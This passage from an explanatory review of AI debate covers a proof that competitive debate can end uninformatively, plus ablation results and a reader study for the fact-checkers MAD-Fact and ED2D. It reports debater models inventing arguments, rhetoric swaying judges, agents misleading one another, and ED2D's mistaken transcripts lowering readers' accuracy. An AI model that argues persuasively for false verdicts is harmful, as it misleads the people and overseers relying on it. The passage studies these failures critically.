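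The proof shows only that the incentive to win is not enough to rule out this outcome, not that competitive debates usually end this way. Chen and colleagues state that the proof is compatible with the positive results of Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues, whose debates reached a more informative equilibrium. Verified quotes are a likely reason. A debater can invent an argument but not a quote that passes the check, which limits what it can say.

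The paper's ranking of the three methods should be treated with more caution. It uses the worst equilibrium for competitive debate and the best one for the other two, so part of the ranking follows from the definitions. It also assumes that collaborating debaters aim to inform the judge. A prompt can instruct them to do this but can't guarantee it, and a debater that believes a false claim will pass it on even when it is trying to inform.

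An ideal judge would never do worse after a debate, because it could ignore it. The models in these experiments did much worse, so the theory understates the danger when rhetoric can sway the judge.

### Debate as a fact-checker

Some systems use debate to check existing claims, usually with a search tool. The search can supply facts that no model knows, so such a system may work well on uncertain questions even if the debate contributes nothing. To tell whether the debate helps, researchers have to test the system without the search and, separately, without the debate.

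#### MAD-Fact

*MAD-Fact* does run this test. One agent splits a long text into single claims. Three others, with roles such as critic and news author, judge each claim and can search the web first. They then discuss the claim in a second round, and the majority decides. The table shows results with GPT-4o-mini on two sets of claims. F1, which weighs precision and recall equally, here measures how well the system identifies false claims.

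| Version | BingCheck, F1 | False claims caught (of 42) | FacToolQA, F1 | False claims caught (of 56) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.73 | 32 | 0.67 | 42 |
| Without the second round | 0.64 | 30 | 0.61 | 37 |
| Without search | 0.57 | 22 | 0.48 | 27 |

Removing search lowered F1 by 16 points on the first set of claims and 19 on the second, about two and three times the respective drops from removing the second round. Discussion among the three agents did not make up for the loss of search, and they caught ten fewer false claims in the first set and 15 fewer in the second.

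The second round added nine and six points, but part of that gain may come from the additional turns rather than the exchange between agents. The shorter version produces three statements per claim and the full one six, and no version let the agents reconsider alone. Even the shorter version includes some exchange, because the agents speak in order and can read what earlier speakers wrote. The test therefore gives a rough idea of the value of a second round but doesn't measure the value of debate itself.

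Comparisons with other fact-checkers suggest a modest benefit at most. With GPT-4o-mini, *MAD-Fact* had the highest F1 score, including two ties, in eight of ten comparisons with two single-agent systems that also search. With the stronger GPT-4o and the same debate rules, it was ahead in six and behind in four. Replacing three copies of one model with three different models slightly lowered the scores for false claims, because the agents misled one another more often. Stopping as soon as all three agents agreed also gave worse overall results than always searching, because a mistake they shared in the first round became final.

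#### ED2D

*Beyond Detection*, which Han, Ma and colleagues presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, describes a much larger system called ED2D. Two teams of four GPT-4o agents debate a news claim over five stages, one team arguing that it is true and the other that it is false. Software searches Wikipedia for relevant passages and labels each as supporting, refuting or neutral. A panel of judge agents then scores both sides on criteria such as factuality and the reliability of sources.

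The researchers ran each type of method with and without retrieved evidence. Snopes25 contains 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes examined in the first half of 2025. GPT-4o's training data ended before then, so it doesn't cover many of the events these claims concern. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts.

| Method | Snopes25, no evidence | Snopes25, evidence | FakeNewsDataset, no evidence | FakeNewsDataset, evidence |
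|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60.0 | 69.4 | 66.3 | 73.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 66.7 | 68.0 | 72.3 | 75.4 |
| Self-reflection | 65.0 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 75.1 |
| Debate between two agents | 68.5 | 70.7 | 74.8 | 77.2 |
| Five-stage debate (ED2D when it has evidence) | 74.1 | 77.9 | 81.7 | 84.5 |

On Snopes25, evidence raised the direct answer's score by 9.4 points and the five-stage debate's by 3.8. When both had evidence, the debate scored 8.5 points higher than the direct answer. Here, unlike in *MAD-Fact*, the debate procedure seems to contribute more than the search for evidence.

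It isn't clear that the arguing caused ED2D's gain over the single-agent methods. The simple debate between two agents beat a direct answer with the same evidence by only 1.3 points, or six claims. ED2D adds eight debaters with specialist profiles, a panel of judges and a scoring scheme. A panel can improve verdicts just by averaging out individual mistakes, and the researchers didn't compare ED2D with a vote that used as many model calls.

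Knowledge may not explain all of the accuracy either. RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, scored 75.3% on Snopes25 without evidence or debate after being fine-tuned to classify claims. It almost certainly had not learned the facts, so the wording of a claim probably reveals a good deal about whether it is true.

Han and colleagues also tested how ED2D's transcripts affect readers' accuracy, with 200 participants. When ED2D had correctly rejected a false claim, reading its transcript raised accuracy from 63.6% to 80.4%, close to the 85.6% scored by people who read the experts' article from Snopes. When ED2D had wrongly accepted a false claim, reading its transcript lowered accuracy from 59.6% to 42.0%. On those claims, people who read the experts' correct article alone scored 81.2%, but those who also read ED2D's mistaken transcript scored 68.0%. ED2D was wrong on 99 of the 448 claims,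 and each time it produced a full debate supporting the wrong verdict.
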